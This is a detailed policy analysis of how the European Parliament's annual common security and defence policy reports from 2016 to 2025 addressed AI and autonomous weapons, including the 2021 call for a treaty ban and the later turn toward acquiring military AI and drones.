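# AI and autonomous weapons in the European Parliament's annual reports on the common security and defence policy

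## What are the annual CSDP reports, and what force do they have?

The common security and defence policy (CSDP) is the part of the European Union's common foreign and security policy (CFSP) that covers civilian and military missions abroad, defence cooperation between member states, and mutual assistance if one of them is attacked. At the end of 2025 the EU had 12 civilian missions, eight military operations and one mixed mission, with around 4,000 personnel on three continents, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2025). These include a military operation in Bosnia and Herzegovina and a naval one that enforces the arms embargo on Libya. National governments control the policy. Their ministers, meeting in the Council of the EU, decide whether to launch a mission and must generally agree unanimously.

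The European Parliament has no vote on those decisions, but the Treaty on European Union requires the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, to consult Parliament on the main choices. The treaty also allows Parliament to put questions and recommendations to the Council. Each year Parliament adopts a resolution on how the EU is carrying out the policy, and these resolutions are the annual CSDP reports. They are long and cover subjects including Russia, NATO, arms procurement, budgets and the state of individual missions. The 2025 report has more than 80 numbered paragraphs, and artificial intelligence is one subject among dozens.

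### From draft to resolution

The responsible committee chooses a member of Parliament (MEP), called the rapporteur, to draft a report. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate the text on their behalf. For the 2022 report, Parltrack, a website that follows parliamentary procedures, lists Tom Vandenkendelaere of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) as rapporteur, with shadows from five other groups, from the Left to the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR). The committees on women's rights and on constitutional affairs also had the right to give an opinion.

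Committee members then propose amendments, and the rapporteur may do so too. Parltrack's *Activities of Tom VANDENKENDELAERE related to 2022/2050(INI)* attributes 32 amendments to Vandenkendelaere, the rapporteur. After that, the committee votes on the text. The Committee on Foreign Affairs (AFET) passed the 2021 report by 41 votes to 17, with 8 abstentions, according to the news site European Interest.

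The report next goes to the plenary, the full Parliament, where MEPs vote on further amendments, and sometimes on single paragraphs or parts of paragraphs, before they vote on the whole. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2026) shows that, for the 2025 report, MEPs voted on paragraph 80 in three parts and faced two rival amendments to paragraph 14. Because MEPs can change the report at this stage, only the adopted text gives Parliament's position, though a committee's version is good evidence of what the committee wanted. After the vote, Parliament's President sends the resolution to the Council, the Commission and other addressees.

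This process takes about four months. The 2025 rapporteur, Thijs Reuten of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), had a draft ready on 26 September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rapporteur Thijs Reuten calls for capability gaps to be filled*. The committee tabled its version on 12 December, and the plenary adopted the European Parliament's *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2026) on 21 January 2026. Because of this schedule, the year in a report's name usually differs from the year of its adoption.

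AFET was responsible for every report up to and including the one for 2024. Its Subcommittee on Security and Defence (SEDE), where the defence specialists sat, could not table a report of its own. The resolution Parliament adopted in February 2022 asked for a fully fledged defence committee, according to the European Parliament's *Implementation of the common security and defence policy*, an official summary of the 2021 report. AFET repeated the request in its text for 2022. SEDE became a full committee in 2025. The 2025 report is its first, as Parliament's research service noted in a briefing also titled *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2026). The two most recent reports therefore come from different committees, which matters when comparing their wording.

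### What a resolution can and cannot do

The annual CSDP reports are own-initiative reports, marked "INI" in their procedure numbers, which Parliament draws up without a proposal from the Commission. The resulting resolution states Parliament's political position. Unlike an EU regulation, directive or decision, it is not legally binding, so the Council, the Commission, national governments and arms manufacturers are all free to ignore it. Parliament can formally request a legislative proposal under a treaty article that obliges the Commission to give reasons if it refuses, but the annual CSDP reports do not use this procedure.

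Parliament and the Council jointly legislated to adopt Regulation (EU) 2021/697, which set up the European Defence Fund, so a condition in that regulation determines which projects can receive money. The same condition in an annual CSDP report would be a request. In Reuten's committee text, for example, Parliament "calls on" member states to review their rules of engagement and "urges" them to ban trade with Russia and Belarus, but neither request automatically leads to action.

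Parliament also has little financial leverage over military missions. It shares control of the EU budget with the Council, but the treaty keeps the cost of operations with military or defence implications out of that budget. In its version of the 2024 report, the European Parliament's *Report on the implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2025), AFET objected to how governments apply this exception, arguing that current practice upsets the balance between the two institutions.

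The Council's voting rules suggest that the reports have limited influence. In January 2020 Parliament asked EU leaders to make majority voting on the CSDP a political priority wherever the treaty permits it, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2020). Two years later it asked member states to assess much the same reform, and unanimity is still the rule.

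The reports can put a position on record and press other institutions to respond to it, and later resolutions can build on that position. The European Parliament's *Report on the implementation of the Common Security and Defence Policy* (2021), a committee text, cites among its starting points a 2014 resolution on armed drones and a resolution of 12 September 2018 on autonomous weapon systems. The committee texts for 2024 and 2025 cite neither. This alone does not show that Parliament had changed its mind, because a new resolution does not repeal an old one. The omission may mean that a demand has lost priority, or that the drafters considered it settled.

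### The reports from 2016 to 2025

The table starts with the report adopted in November 2016 so that it includes two reports from before the September 2018 resolution on autonomous weapon systems. The last column gives votes in favour as a share of all votes, including abstentions.

| Report year | Adopted | Procedure | Committee | Rapporteur | For–against–abstentions | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
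| 2016 | 23 November 2016 | 2016/2067(INI) | AFET | Ioan Mircea Paşcu (S&D) | 386–237–74 | 55% |
| 2017 | 13 December 2017 | 2017/2123(INI) | AFET | Michael Gahler (EPP) | 368–237–61 | 55% |
| 2018 | 12 December 2018 | 2018/2099(INI) | AFET | Ioan Mircea Paşcu (S&D) | 376–215–41 | 59% |
| 2019 | 15 January 2020 | 2019/2135(INI) | AFET | Arnaud Danjean (EPP) | 496–113–103 | 70% |
| 2020 | 20 January 2021 | 2020/2207(INI) | AFET | Sven Mikser (S&D) | 387–180–119 | 56% |
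| 2021 | 17 February 2022 | 2021/2183(INI) | AFET | Nathalie Loiseau (Renew) | 369–197–123 | 54% |
| 2022 | 18 January 2023 | 2022/2050(INI) | AFET | Tom Vandenkendelaere (EPP) | 459–93–85 | 72% |
| 2023 | 28 February 2024 | A9-0403/2023 (report number) | AFET | – | 350–91–96 | 65% |
| 2024 | 2 April 2025 | 2024/2082(INI) | AFET | Nicolás Pascual de la Parte (EPP) | 399–198–71 | 60% |
| 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 2025/2165(INI) | SEDE | Thijs Reuten (S&D) | 395–197–70 | 60% |

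Three rows of the table need explanation. For 2017, an official summary, the European Parliament's *Annual report on the implementation of the common security and defence policy*, gives 161 abstentions, which would make 766 votes when Parliament had only 751 seats. The press release, the European Parliament's *MEPs advocate stronger EU foreign and defence policy*, gives 61, which must be right. Danjean's *Report on the implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2019) has no year in its title, and Parliament's database labels it "annual report 2018". The table lists it under 2019 because Parliament had already adopted a different report in December 2018. For 2023, HowTheyVote.eu's *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* identifies the text by its report number and doesn't name a rapporteur.

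Parliament's summaries record the remaining early votes: *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* for 2016, *Annual report on the implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2018), *Implementation of the Common Security and Defence Policy* (2021) for the 2020 report, and *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2023) for the 2022 report. At the time, the Brussels news service Agence Europe named Paşcu as rapporteur in *European Parliament calls for greater strategic autonomy for EU* and *MEPs support a strong EU defence policy*, Mikser in *MEPs adopt their annual reports on foreign policy*, and Loiseau in *European Parliament calls for an EU security and defence doctrine*.

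Support was weakest on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and strongest eleven months later. It has since fallen to 60 per cent. Every rapporteur in the table comes from the EPP, the S&D or the liberal Renew group, and these three groups also cast most of the votes in favour. In January 2026 they cast 348 of the 395, according to HowTheyVote.eu. The Greens split, with 36 for and 15 against. Most of the ECR abstained, as it had the year before.

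These totals are very weak evidence of MEPs' views on AI, because the final vote is on the whole resolution. In January 2026, nearly all members of the Left and the far-right Patriots for Europe opposed it, presumably for different reasons. An MEP who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons could have voted either way.

### How to read the passages on technology

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that can select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack. This excludes a drone steered by radio, because its pilot picks the target, and a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, because its targets are not people. Meaningful human control is the requirement that a person keeps real control over selecting and attacking targets. An operator who approves whatever the machine proposes, without the time or information to judge it, does not have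 meaningful control. Governments have never agreed on how much control is enough, so the term can mean different things in different texts.

Passages on AI, drones and autonomous weapons in the reports do one of four things, and some do more than one.

- They seek limits on a technology. A call for an international ban on LAWS is the clearest case.
- They seek to acquire it. Paragraph 3 of Reuten's committee text wants Europe to strengthen its capabilities in drones, among other areas, in order to deter Russia.
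- They treat it as an enemy threat. Paragraph 2 of the same text is concerned with shooting down airborne threats, and with Russian-linked ships that may have launched drones at critical infrastructure.
- They seek rules for its responsible use. The 2021 report wanted the EU to lead global efforts towards a regulatory framework for AI-enabled weapons.

The hardest distinction to draw is between limits and rules. A ban rules out a weapon, while rules on responsible use allow armed forces to have it under certain conditions. A "regulatory framework" could contain either, so its classification depends on the surrounding sentences.

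Recitals, which begin with "whereas", give background, while numbered operative paragraphs set out positions or demands. Recital J of Reuten's text lists AI among Europe's defence priorities, but it is describing a white paper by the Commission and the High Representative. This is weaker evidence of what Parliament wants than a demand for AI in an operative paragraph would be.

Counting words is a poor substitute for this kind of reading. Neighbouring paragraphs of Reuten's text mention drones first as a danger and then as something to buy. "Autonomy" is even harder to count usefully, because in these reports it usually means strategic autonomy, the EU's ability to act without depending on others. Parliament found that term vague enough to ask the Council for a formal definition in January 2021. The official summary of the January 2020 resolution uses "autonomy" or "autonomously" eight times,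 but never about machines. Six uses are "strategic autonomy", one concerns the EU's ability to take its own decisions in a crisis, and one concerns the independence of the EU and NATO from each other. In recital T of AFET's text for the 2024 report, however, AI enables "autonomous systems" on the battlefield, and the word refers to weapons and other military technology.

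## What did the reports say about autonomous weapons up to February 2022?

In its report for 2021, adopted in February 2022, Parliament called for an international treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. MEPs had made similar demands in separate resolutions in 2014, 2018 and January 2021. Those resolutions are good evidence of what a majority of MEPs wanted at the time. But each annual CSDP report had its own rapporteur and negotiations, and groups that had agreed on a ban in one text could leave it out of another. So neither the resolutions nor the 2021 report shows whether the five previous annual reports, for 2016 to 2020, also called for a ban.

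### The demand for a ban in the 2021 report

The Official Journal of the European Union (2022) printed the text that Parliament adopted on 17 February 2022. The table lists its main passages on AI, automation and emerging technology, all of which are operative paragraphs. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in the last row, is a UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately.

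| Paragraph | Addressed to | What Parliament wanted | Type of passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | EU institutions and member states | Further improvement of their cyber and automated technologies | Acquisition, enemy threat |
| 62 | Member states taking part in NATO's innovation fund | No overlap between that fund and the European Defence Fund | Acquisition |
| 70 | Nobody in particular | Use of emerging technologies throughout the EU, with control over how they are used, and analysis of AI's impact on defence | Acquisition, enemy threat, rules |
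| 71 | The EU | Leadership of global efforts to regulate the development and use of AI-enabled weapons | Rules |
| 71 | The High Representative, member states and the European Council | A joint position ensuring meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons | Limits |
| 71 | Nobody in particular | International negotiations on a binding treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons | Limits |
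| 71 | Nobody in particular | Continued work on LAWS under the CCW, then the only international forum discussing them | Limits |

The rest of paragraph 71 clarifies what Parliament meant by a regulatory framework. Parliament wanted rules for AI-enabled weapons in general, which implies that armed forces could have some of them, and a ban on fully autonomous ones.

Parliament did not define "fully autonomous", so it is unclear which weapons the treaty would ban. Suppose a drone finds and chooses its own targets, and an operator has two seconds to approve each strike. The treaty might allow this drone, since a person approves every attack and it is arguably not fully autonomous. But the operator has no time to judge the target, so the drone would lack the meaningful human control that Parliament wanted in the EU's joint position. On this reading, only a common EU policy would cover weapons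 with a token human role, and that is a weaker safeguard than a treaty. In another respect, the ban is broader than a ban on LAWS, because Parliament left out the word "lethal" when describing the treaty. It could therefore also cover a weapon that attacks only radars or empty vehicles.

The demand was already in paragraph 70 of the committee version that AFET sent to the plenary. The plenary kept it while changing other parts of the report. For example, MEPs limited a call for defence spending of at least 2 per cent of GDP to the member states in NATO, and added a paragraph supporting the nuclear agreement with Iran.

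Parliament put its call for a ban among the paragraphs on military capabilities, not under the later heading on arms control and disarmament. The European Parliament's official summary mentions AI-enabled weapons under arms control, but it includes only the regulatory framework, so anyone relying on the summary would miss the ban.

### The separate resolutions behind it

Parliament had adopted at least four other texts against autonomous weapons since 2014. They differ in what they would prohibit and in how.

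| Text | For–against–abstentions | What Parliament wanted to prohibit | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution on armed drones, 27 February 2014 | 534–49 (for–against) | Fully autonomous weapons that can carry out strikes without human intervention | A ban on development, production and use |
| Text of 5 July 2018 | 390–103–110 | Weapon systems that lack human control over the use of force | Urgent negotiation of an international ban |
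| Resolution on autonomous weapon systems, 12 September 2018 | 566–47–73 | Weapon systems without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets | A common EU position and negotiations on a binding treaty |
| Resolution on AI and international law, 20 January 2021 | 364–274–52 | LAWS | An EU strategy to prohibit them |

The 2014 clause is the most direct of the four. MEPs asked member states and the High Representative, among others, to "ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons", according to *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018) by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty. A government could have met the MEPs' demand through national law, without waiting for other countries to agree. The clause did not cover remotely piloted drones.

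By 2018 Parliament was asking for international negotiations. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe* records that Parliament made this demand on 5 July, shortly before UN talks in Geneva that August. The 88 countries at those talks broadly agreed that people should keep some form of control over weapons, but not on how to achieve it. *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018) lists the United States, Russia, South Korea and Israel as the strongest opponents of a ban. Conn wrote the article for the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against these weapons.

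Parliament voted again on 12 September 2018, on a resolution devoted entirely to autonomous weapons. The Greens initiated it, and six political groups, including the EPP, the S&D and the liberals, tabled the final text. Under its definition, a weapon is a LAWS if no person has meaningful control over its "critical functions", which are choosing a target and attacking it. According to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), these weapons range from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight.

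That range is very wide, yet Parliament also stated that EU forces operated no LAWS. European forces already had missiles with some ability to pick out targets, so both statements can be true only if a person's decision to launch a missile counts as meaningful control over what it hits. If it does, many other weapons might also count as being under meaningful control.

MEPs justified the resolution by citing fears of an uncontrolled arms race and unresolved ethical and legal questions about human control. They also warned that autonomous weapons could malfunction because of badly written code or a cyberattack. Their evidence included an open letter of August 2017, in which 116 founders of robotics and AI companies called on governments to prevent an arms race.

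The resolution's two main demands were that member states and EU leaders adopt a common position ensuring meaningful human control, "including during deployment", and work towards negotiations on a treaty prohibiting LAWS, as Conn reported. Parliament wanted the common position before CCW members met in November 2018. It also signalled that it would seek limits on what the future European Defence Fund could pay for. The Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018) described the aim as keeping the fund's money out of research on such weapons.

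A common position would have been hard to reach, because the governments disagreed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots set out where several of them stood in September 2018:

- Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument.
- France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration. Germany regarded it as a step towards new law, and France as the end goal.
- Italy thought that existing rules could deal with the concerns.
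- Ireland considered it premature to negotiate new law.
- The Netherlands opposed new law and held that good programming before deployment could provide meaningful human control.

The words "during deployment" conflict with the Dutch view, because careful programming happens before a weapon is used and Parliament wanted control to continue while it was operating. The 2021 report again demanded meaningful human control over critical functions but left out "during deployment", so it is easier to reconcile with the Dutch view.

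The January 2021 resolution came from a report by Gilles Lebreton, a French MEP, who argued that AI must remain a tool for assisting decisions. The defence publication Janes reported in *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI* that Parliament insisted on an EU strategy to prohibit LAWS. The resolution was supported by 53 per cent of those voting, compared with 83 per cent in September 2018. This is weak evidence that support for a ban had fallen, because MEPs were voting on an 18-page report about military AI more broadly. They adopted the annual CSDP report for 2020 separately on the same day, so the resolution's demand for a prohibition does not mean that the annual report made the same demand.

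The wording of the 2021 report is closest to that of the two older resolutions. It combines the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" from the 2014 resolution with the binding treaty and common position from the September 2018 resolution. AFET's text cites both of these resolutions but not the January 2021 resolution on AI.

### The EPP's case against tight restrictions

The 2018 majority was less united than the vote suggests. A week before the vote, the EPP, Parliament's largest group, proposed its own text. In *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, Gahler, Preda and colleagues (2018) asked for a common EU position with provisions on meaningful human control, but not for a treaty or a ban.

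The EPP defined an autonomous weapon much more narrowly than Parliament eventually did. A weapon would count only if its makers had specifically designed it to modify its own built-in logic, disregard its original task and change its rules of engagement without human interaction. A drone programmed to search an area and destroy any truck it finds could fall under the definition Parliament adopted, because it chooses which truck to attack. It would not be autonomous under the EPP's definition, because it carries out its original task under fixed rules. A ban based on the EPP's definition would affect almost no weapon that an army would want to buy, since few commanders would use a weapon that disregards its original task.

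The EPP's test for human control was also easier to pass. An operator only had to be able to change the weapon's task or stop an attack in order to comply with the laws of war. An operator who watches a drone and can call it off would have meaningful control, even if the drone had selected every target. The motion set one firm limit, which was that humans should decide whether to attack an aircraft with people on board. It excluded defensive systems that shoot down missiles, munitions and aircraft from the category of LAWS.

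Gahler and colleagues justified this caution on military grounds. They argued that if the EU restricted itself too much and other major powers did not follow, it risked losing a technological edge and giving up advantages on future battlefields. This is a serious objection to a ban that only Europeans observe, but a weaker one to the treaty Parliament wanted, which would bind every country that joined. The countries most opposed to a ban could still refuse to join. The motion also called for legal and ethical training for operators of "future autonomous weapon systems", which suggests that its drafters expected armed forces to have them.

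The EPP nevertheless joined the other groups in tabling the resolution that Parliament adopted, which had a wider definition and called for a treaty. But two signatories of the earlier motion also drafted annual reports. Michael Gahler had been rapporteur for the 2017 CSDP report, and David McAllister wrote the CFSP report that MEPs debated together with Arnaud Danjean's CSDP report in January 2020 (European Parliament, 2020). Since some of the MEPs who drafted the annual reports had doubts about tight restrictions, those reports may not have repeated the call for a ban.

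### Support for military capability in the same years

Even before 2022, Parliament wanted a stronger European defence as well as restraint. Danjean's report, adopted in January 2020, argued mainly for the stronger defence. It used the term "strategic autonomy" 30 times, according to Agence Europe's *EU needs strategic autonomy, say MEPs*. Danjean argued that the EU could not play a decisive role in external crises, partly because it lacked investment, capabilities and forces able to work together. He also blamed governments for being politically reluctant to use the powers the treaties already gave them.

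This is an argument for military capability in general, and someone could accept all of it and still want to ban autonomous weapons, since an army can be well equipped without them. Parliament's official summary of the report uses "autonomy" only in its political senses, but that does not prove the full text ignored autonomous weapons. The summaries of the September 2018 resolution and the 2021 report both omit the demand for a treaty, even though it was one of the resolution's main demands and also appears in the 2021 report.

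There is also some doubt about how much support Danjean's report had. The European Parliament's summary recorded 496 votes in favour, but Agence Europe reported 364, with 266 against and 77 abstentions. On Agence Europe's count, 51 per cent voted in favour, which would make it the least popular of the annual reports from 2016 to 2021 rather than the most popular.

The 2021 report contains more specific support for military technology. In paragraph 70, just before the demand for a ban, Parliament wanted emerging technologies to be "applied and used throughout the Union", while keeping in mind the need to control their use. It asked for an analysis of AI's impact on security and defence that would cover both malicious uses of AI and member states' use of AI to counter them. These requests are consistent with the demand for a ban. A government could, for instance, buy an AI system that detects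 cyberattacks while supporting a treaty against autonomous weapons, because such a system does not select people to kill.

The other passages are mostly about money and industrial cooperation. In paragraph 62 Parliament took note of NATO's innovation fund for emerging and disruptive technologies, which 16 EU countries and the United Kingdom had signed up to. It was concerned that the fund would duplicate the work of the European Defence Fund, but attached no condition about human control. Elsewhere it regretted cuts to the European Defence Fund and asked for a larger budget after 2027. It welcomed the regulation establishing the fund, which bars funding for certain lethal autonomous weapons. Parliament also said that a future combat aircraft system and a new battle tank system, which some member states were developing outside the EU framework, were important for European military capabilities.

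AFET's version contains two further signs of interest in technology. The committee proposed considering regular naval exercises that combine crewed and uncrewed equipment. In the preamble's citations, it described AI, space capabilities and quantum computing as new opportunities for mankind that also create challenges for defence and require "a clear strategy and consensus among allies". These passages are weaker evidence than the demand for a ban, because the first is only a proposal to consider exercises and the second, as part of the preamble, does not call for anything to be bought or built.

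## What have the reports said about AI and autonomy since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine?

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, one week after Parliament had called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Neither that call nor the demand for meaningful human control appears in the committee text for the 2023 report or in the resolutions that Parliament adopted for 2024 and 2025. MEPs still wrote about AI, mainly as something that hostile states would use against Europe or that European armed forces needed. In the 2024 report they also asked for rules on the responsible use of AI, but they did not repeat that request for 2025.

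The 2022 report's position on AI is less clear. The European Parliament's official summary opens with a combination of military and non-military threats that MEPs considered the most complex since the end of the Cold War. *Annual report on the common security and defence policy (CSDP), 2022* (2023), a briefing by Parliament's research service before the vote, lists the main subjects as Russia's aggression and the EU's response, the Strategic Compass (a defence plan that EU governments had approved in March 2022), EU defence initiatives and parliamentary scrutiny. AI is not on the list, but this is weak evidence that the report left it out, because the official summary of the 2021 report omits the ban even though the resolution contains it. The earliest clear sign of a change is in AFET's text for 2023.

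### 2023: AI as an enemy's tool

Sven Mikser of the S&D, who had also drafted the 2020 report, was the rapporteur for 2023. AFET approved his text on 28 November 2023 by 42 votes to 8, with 6 abstentions. The wording below comes from the committee's version, before the plenary vote in February 2024.

The European Parliament committee's fullest statement on AI is in recital Aa, which concerns hybrid threats, which are attacks that combine military force with means such as sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation. The committee predicts that future attackers will combine information warfare, rapid troop movements and mass cyberattacks with surveillance and strike systems in space. Advanced AI would make this possible, together with quantum computing, hypersonic missiles, biological warfare and "increasingly 'intelligent' drone swarm technologies".

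A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their movements. An operator would struggle to judge every target for hundreds of armed drones at once, so a large swarm might have to select some targets itself. AFET was therefore describing something close to a LAWS, but only as a weapon that others might use against Europe. It did not consider whether European forces should have swarms too or whether a treaty should ban them for everyone, and because the passage is a recital, it contains no request.

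The operative paragraphs on AI are about more ordinary dangers and uses. In paragraph 46 the committee expressed serious concern about AI-driven disinformation, including fake websites and images, especially before elections. It wanted EU institutions to work with companies, researchers and civil society against the "weaponisation of new technologies", which in this context means propaganda. Paragraph 52, on secure communications for EU missions, is the only operative paragraph that presents AI as useful to the EU. The committee expected AI and quantum computing to play an important role in such communications.

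AFET showed more interest in drones. It wanted the EU mission training Ukrainian soldiers to keep teaching drone use and defence against drones. It also welcomed progress on unmanned systems under permanent structured cooperation (PESCO), the framework in which member states develop military capabilities together. Neither passage is clearly about autonomy, because an unmanned vehicle may have a remote pilot. The text uses the words "autonomous" and "autonomy" several times, but only to describe sanctions, access to space and the EU's independence.

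In paragraphs 89 and 90, where a call to ban autonomous weapons would naturally have gone, the committee called for much more investment in arms control and disarmament, asked governments to comply fully with the EU's rules on arms exports, and supported the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It did not mention these weapons. It had also stopped citing the 2014 resolution on armed drones and the September 2018 resolution on autonomous weapon systems.

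Three MEPs from the Left, Özlem Alev Demirel, Clare Daly and Mick Wallace, attached a minority position to the text. They rejected the text for encouraging military spending and complained that it offered "only empty words on disarmament and arms export control", but they did not object to the missing ban either. Their statement is short, but the omission suggests that autonomous weapons were not a major point of dispute in the committee that autumn.

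### 2024: opportunities and "profound risks"

The 2024 report, which the European Parliament adopted on 2 April 2025, covers military AI in far more depth. Recital V (recital T in AFET's version) is the most direct statement on the subject in any of the reports since the invasion. In it, MEPs observed that bringing AI into defence, "including weapon technologies", allows autonomous systems, predictive analytics and better decision-making to play a significant role on battlefields, and they saw "both unprecedented opportunities and profound risks" in this.

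Parliament did not explain what the risks were. In September 2018 it had named specific dangers, including an arms race and malfunctioning weapons. Recital V does not make clear whether MEPs still had these in mind or were thinking of Russian and Chinese AI. It shows that they knew AI was entering weapons and thought this carried risks, but none of the operative paragraphs addresses the risks of autonomous systems in particular.

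The dangers that MEPs described in detail came from enemies. Recital AC repeats the 2023 passage on hybrid threats almost word for word, including the "intelligent" drone swarms. Paragraph 145 repeats most of it again, but says that AI and the other technologies will "possibly" enable these attacks, whereas the recital says they "will". Parliament added that AI could help to undermine democratic institutions, spread disinformation, disrupt critical infrastructure and influence public opinion through automated operations. Whether or not the plenary kept the committee's wording in the 2023 report, it approved very similar wording a year later.

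In paragraph 56, which has the same emphasis, MEPs again asked the Commission for a detailed analysis of how adversaries might misuse AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, biotechnology and other technologies, along with a list of proposed EU responses. The analysis Parliament requested in the 2021 report would also have covered member states' use of AI to counter such misuse.

Other paragraphs are about obtaining the technology. In paragraph 46, Parliament supported European defence projects of common interest, which are joint projects to develop capabilities too expensive for a single country. It wanted the projects to support AI, drones, anti-drone technology, long-range strikes, missiles and air transport, among other things. It also advised the EU to concentrate where possible on European technologies that were proven and quickly available. That advice favours proven equipment over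 experimental AI, which weakens the paragraph's support for autonomous weapons. In paragraph 83, Parliament welcomed a European Investment Bank initiative that supports AI and quantum projects with civilian and military uses.

Paragraph 57 combines acquisition with rules. Parliament asked the Commission to propose a "drone package" containing:

- plans and money for research into drones and anti-drone systems, drawing on Ukraine's experience and open to Ukrainian companies
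- an industrial programme for developing, producing and buying these systems jointly
- a regulation on the use of drones "in civilian and military contexts".

A regulation is binding, so this is a stronger legal instrument than anything else Parliament requested for military technology in the 2024 report. But MEPs did not say what it should contain. It could forbid drones to attack people without a human decision, or only set rules on who may fly where, so the request cannot count as one for limits on autonomous weapons.

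### Paragraph 55 in detail

Paragraph 55 of the 2024 report contains Parliament's main demands on military AI, and it includes a call for rules within a broader case for acquiring the technology. Parliament first highlighted the important role of AI, quantum computing, cloud computing and robotics in defence. It then argued that developing and using them would require more investment and research, coordinated by the EU. The stated aim was as much industrial as military: to keep the EU's defence suppliers "at the forefront of innovation".

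MEPs next complained that the European Defence Fund's long funding cycles were preventing the Commission from getting money to research projects in time. They wanted a faster, more flexible approach for disruptive technologies. It would build on the innovation hub of the European Defence Agency, through which member states cooperate on military equipment, and draw on the work of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research.

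Parliament complained about the fund's delays but did not ask to change the rule that bars it from financing certain lethal autonomous weapons. Someone who wanted to ban autonomous weapons could make the same complaint, since the fund also pays for unrelated research.

Parliament ends the paragraph by asking the EU to lead in promoting research into the military applications of AI and in "establishing governance frameworks for the responsible development and use of this technology". This is the closest it came in the 2024 report to its earlier position on AI-enabled weapons. In the 2021 report, it had wanted worldwide regulation alongside the ban and the joint position on human control. In 2024, it did not specify what the frameworks should contain, whether they should be binding or whether they should apply beyond the EU.

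If a company is developing software that recognises tanks in drone video, the request for quicker funding could help it finish sooner. The request for governance might lead to testing standards or a rule on who is responsible for mistakes, but it leaves open whether a soldier must approve each attack. A governance framework could include a ban on some weapons, so paragraph 55 does not contradict the older position. But "responsible development and use" implies that armed forces will have military AI, and anyone who wants a ban would have to add it.

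### Arms control in the 2024 report

The 2024 report has a separate section on arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament (paragraphs 158 to 163). It covers the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, arms exports, efforts to revive international arms control, and chemical weapons dumped in the Baltic, Adriatic and North seas. It also covers the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines and which some member states were considering leaving. The European Parliament condemned the Russian threats that led them to consider this, but did not criticise their governments.

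This section does not mention autonomous weapons, and nowhere else in the resolution did Parliament call for a treaty on them or for meaningful human control over them. The section does cover newer technologies. In paragraph 161, Parliament wanted the EU to take an active role on weapons of mass destruction and on "dual-use digital surveillance and manipulation tools". In paragraph 163, it wanted to stop sensitive emerging technologies from reaching "destinations of concern" outside the EU, which would restrict who can obtain them from Europe but leave European armed forces free to use them.

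In paragraph 82 Parliament welcomed a clarification by the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU financial regulator, that only companies dealing in weapons prohibited by international law automatically lose access to funds. Because no treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, a company that makes them would not be automatically excluded on that ground. It might be if the treaty Parliament wanted in 2022 existed. MEPs were trying to help defence companies in general to raise money, and there is no sign that they had autonomous weapons in mind.

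### 2025: AI as an item on a list

In the 2025 report, which the European Parliament adopted on 21 January 2026, AI appears only twice. Both mentions are in lists of military capabilities from a white paper on defence readiness that the Commission and the High Representative presented on 19 March 2025. Recital L, which was recital J in the committee's text, describes the white paper's priorities. In paragraph 33 Parliament endorsed them, declaring it "critical to develop" the following:

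- air and missile defence
- artillery, ammunition and missiles
- drones and counter-drone systems
- military mobility, meaning the ability to move troops and equipment quickly across Europe
- AI, quantum technology, and cyber and electronic warfare
- strategic enablers, such as aircraft that refuel others in flight
- protection of critical infrastructure.

In paragraph 33, an operative paragraph, MEPs clearly demanded military AI, but the text shows little about what they wanted it to do. They adopted a list written by others, and software for planning repairs would satisfy it just as well as software for choosing targets. In the same paragraph, they also named "autonomy" as one of the EU's weaknesses in deterring attack, but they meant the EU's own autonomy, which has no connection with AI.

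Parliament was much more specific about drones. Most of paragraph 35 is about detecting and destroying hostile ones, and MEPs worried about the high cost. They argued that lasers and high-power microwaves could bring down drones, rockets and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it) for a fraction of the price of an interceptor missile. Such a defence would not be a LAWS even if it fired automatically.

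The same paragraph also calls for more cooperation on drones in training, certification, production, battlefield coordination and "real-time targeting". Real-time targeting comes closest to the functions that Parliament once insisted people must control. It can be done without autonomy if, for example, a drone crew spots a vehicle and sends its position to an artillery unit, whose commander decides whether to fire. Software could also do much of that work with little human involvement. Parliament attached no condition distinguishing between the two.

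MEPs also continued to call for faster innovation. In paragraph 42 they welcomed efforts to speed up decisions at the European Defence Fund, particularly on disruptive technologies. These efforts addressed a complaint they had made the previous year. In paragraph 44 they called for a "European DARPA" with sufficient funding, going further than the 2024 report, which had treated the American agency as a source of ideas for existing EU research funding.

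The 2025 report mentions machine autonomy once, in paragraph 46. The European Parliament urged European armed forces and defence companies to learn "critical lessons" from Ukraine's innovations, especially in "unmanned and autonomous systems", and from the tactics used in combat. Such a system could be a robot that carries supplies or a drone that continues to its target after jamming has cut off its pilot, and MEPs did not exclude the drone. They also did not ask armed forces to study the legal or ethical problems that such systems had raised in Ukraine. The passage is the report's strongest evidence of interest in autonomous military technology, though a call to learn from these systems is weaker than a call to buy them.

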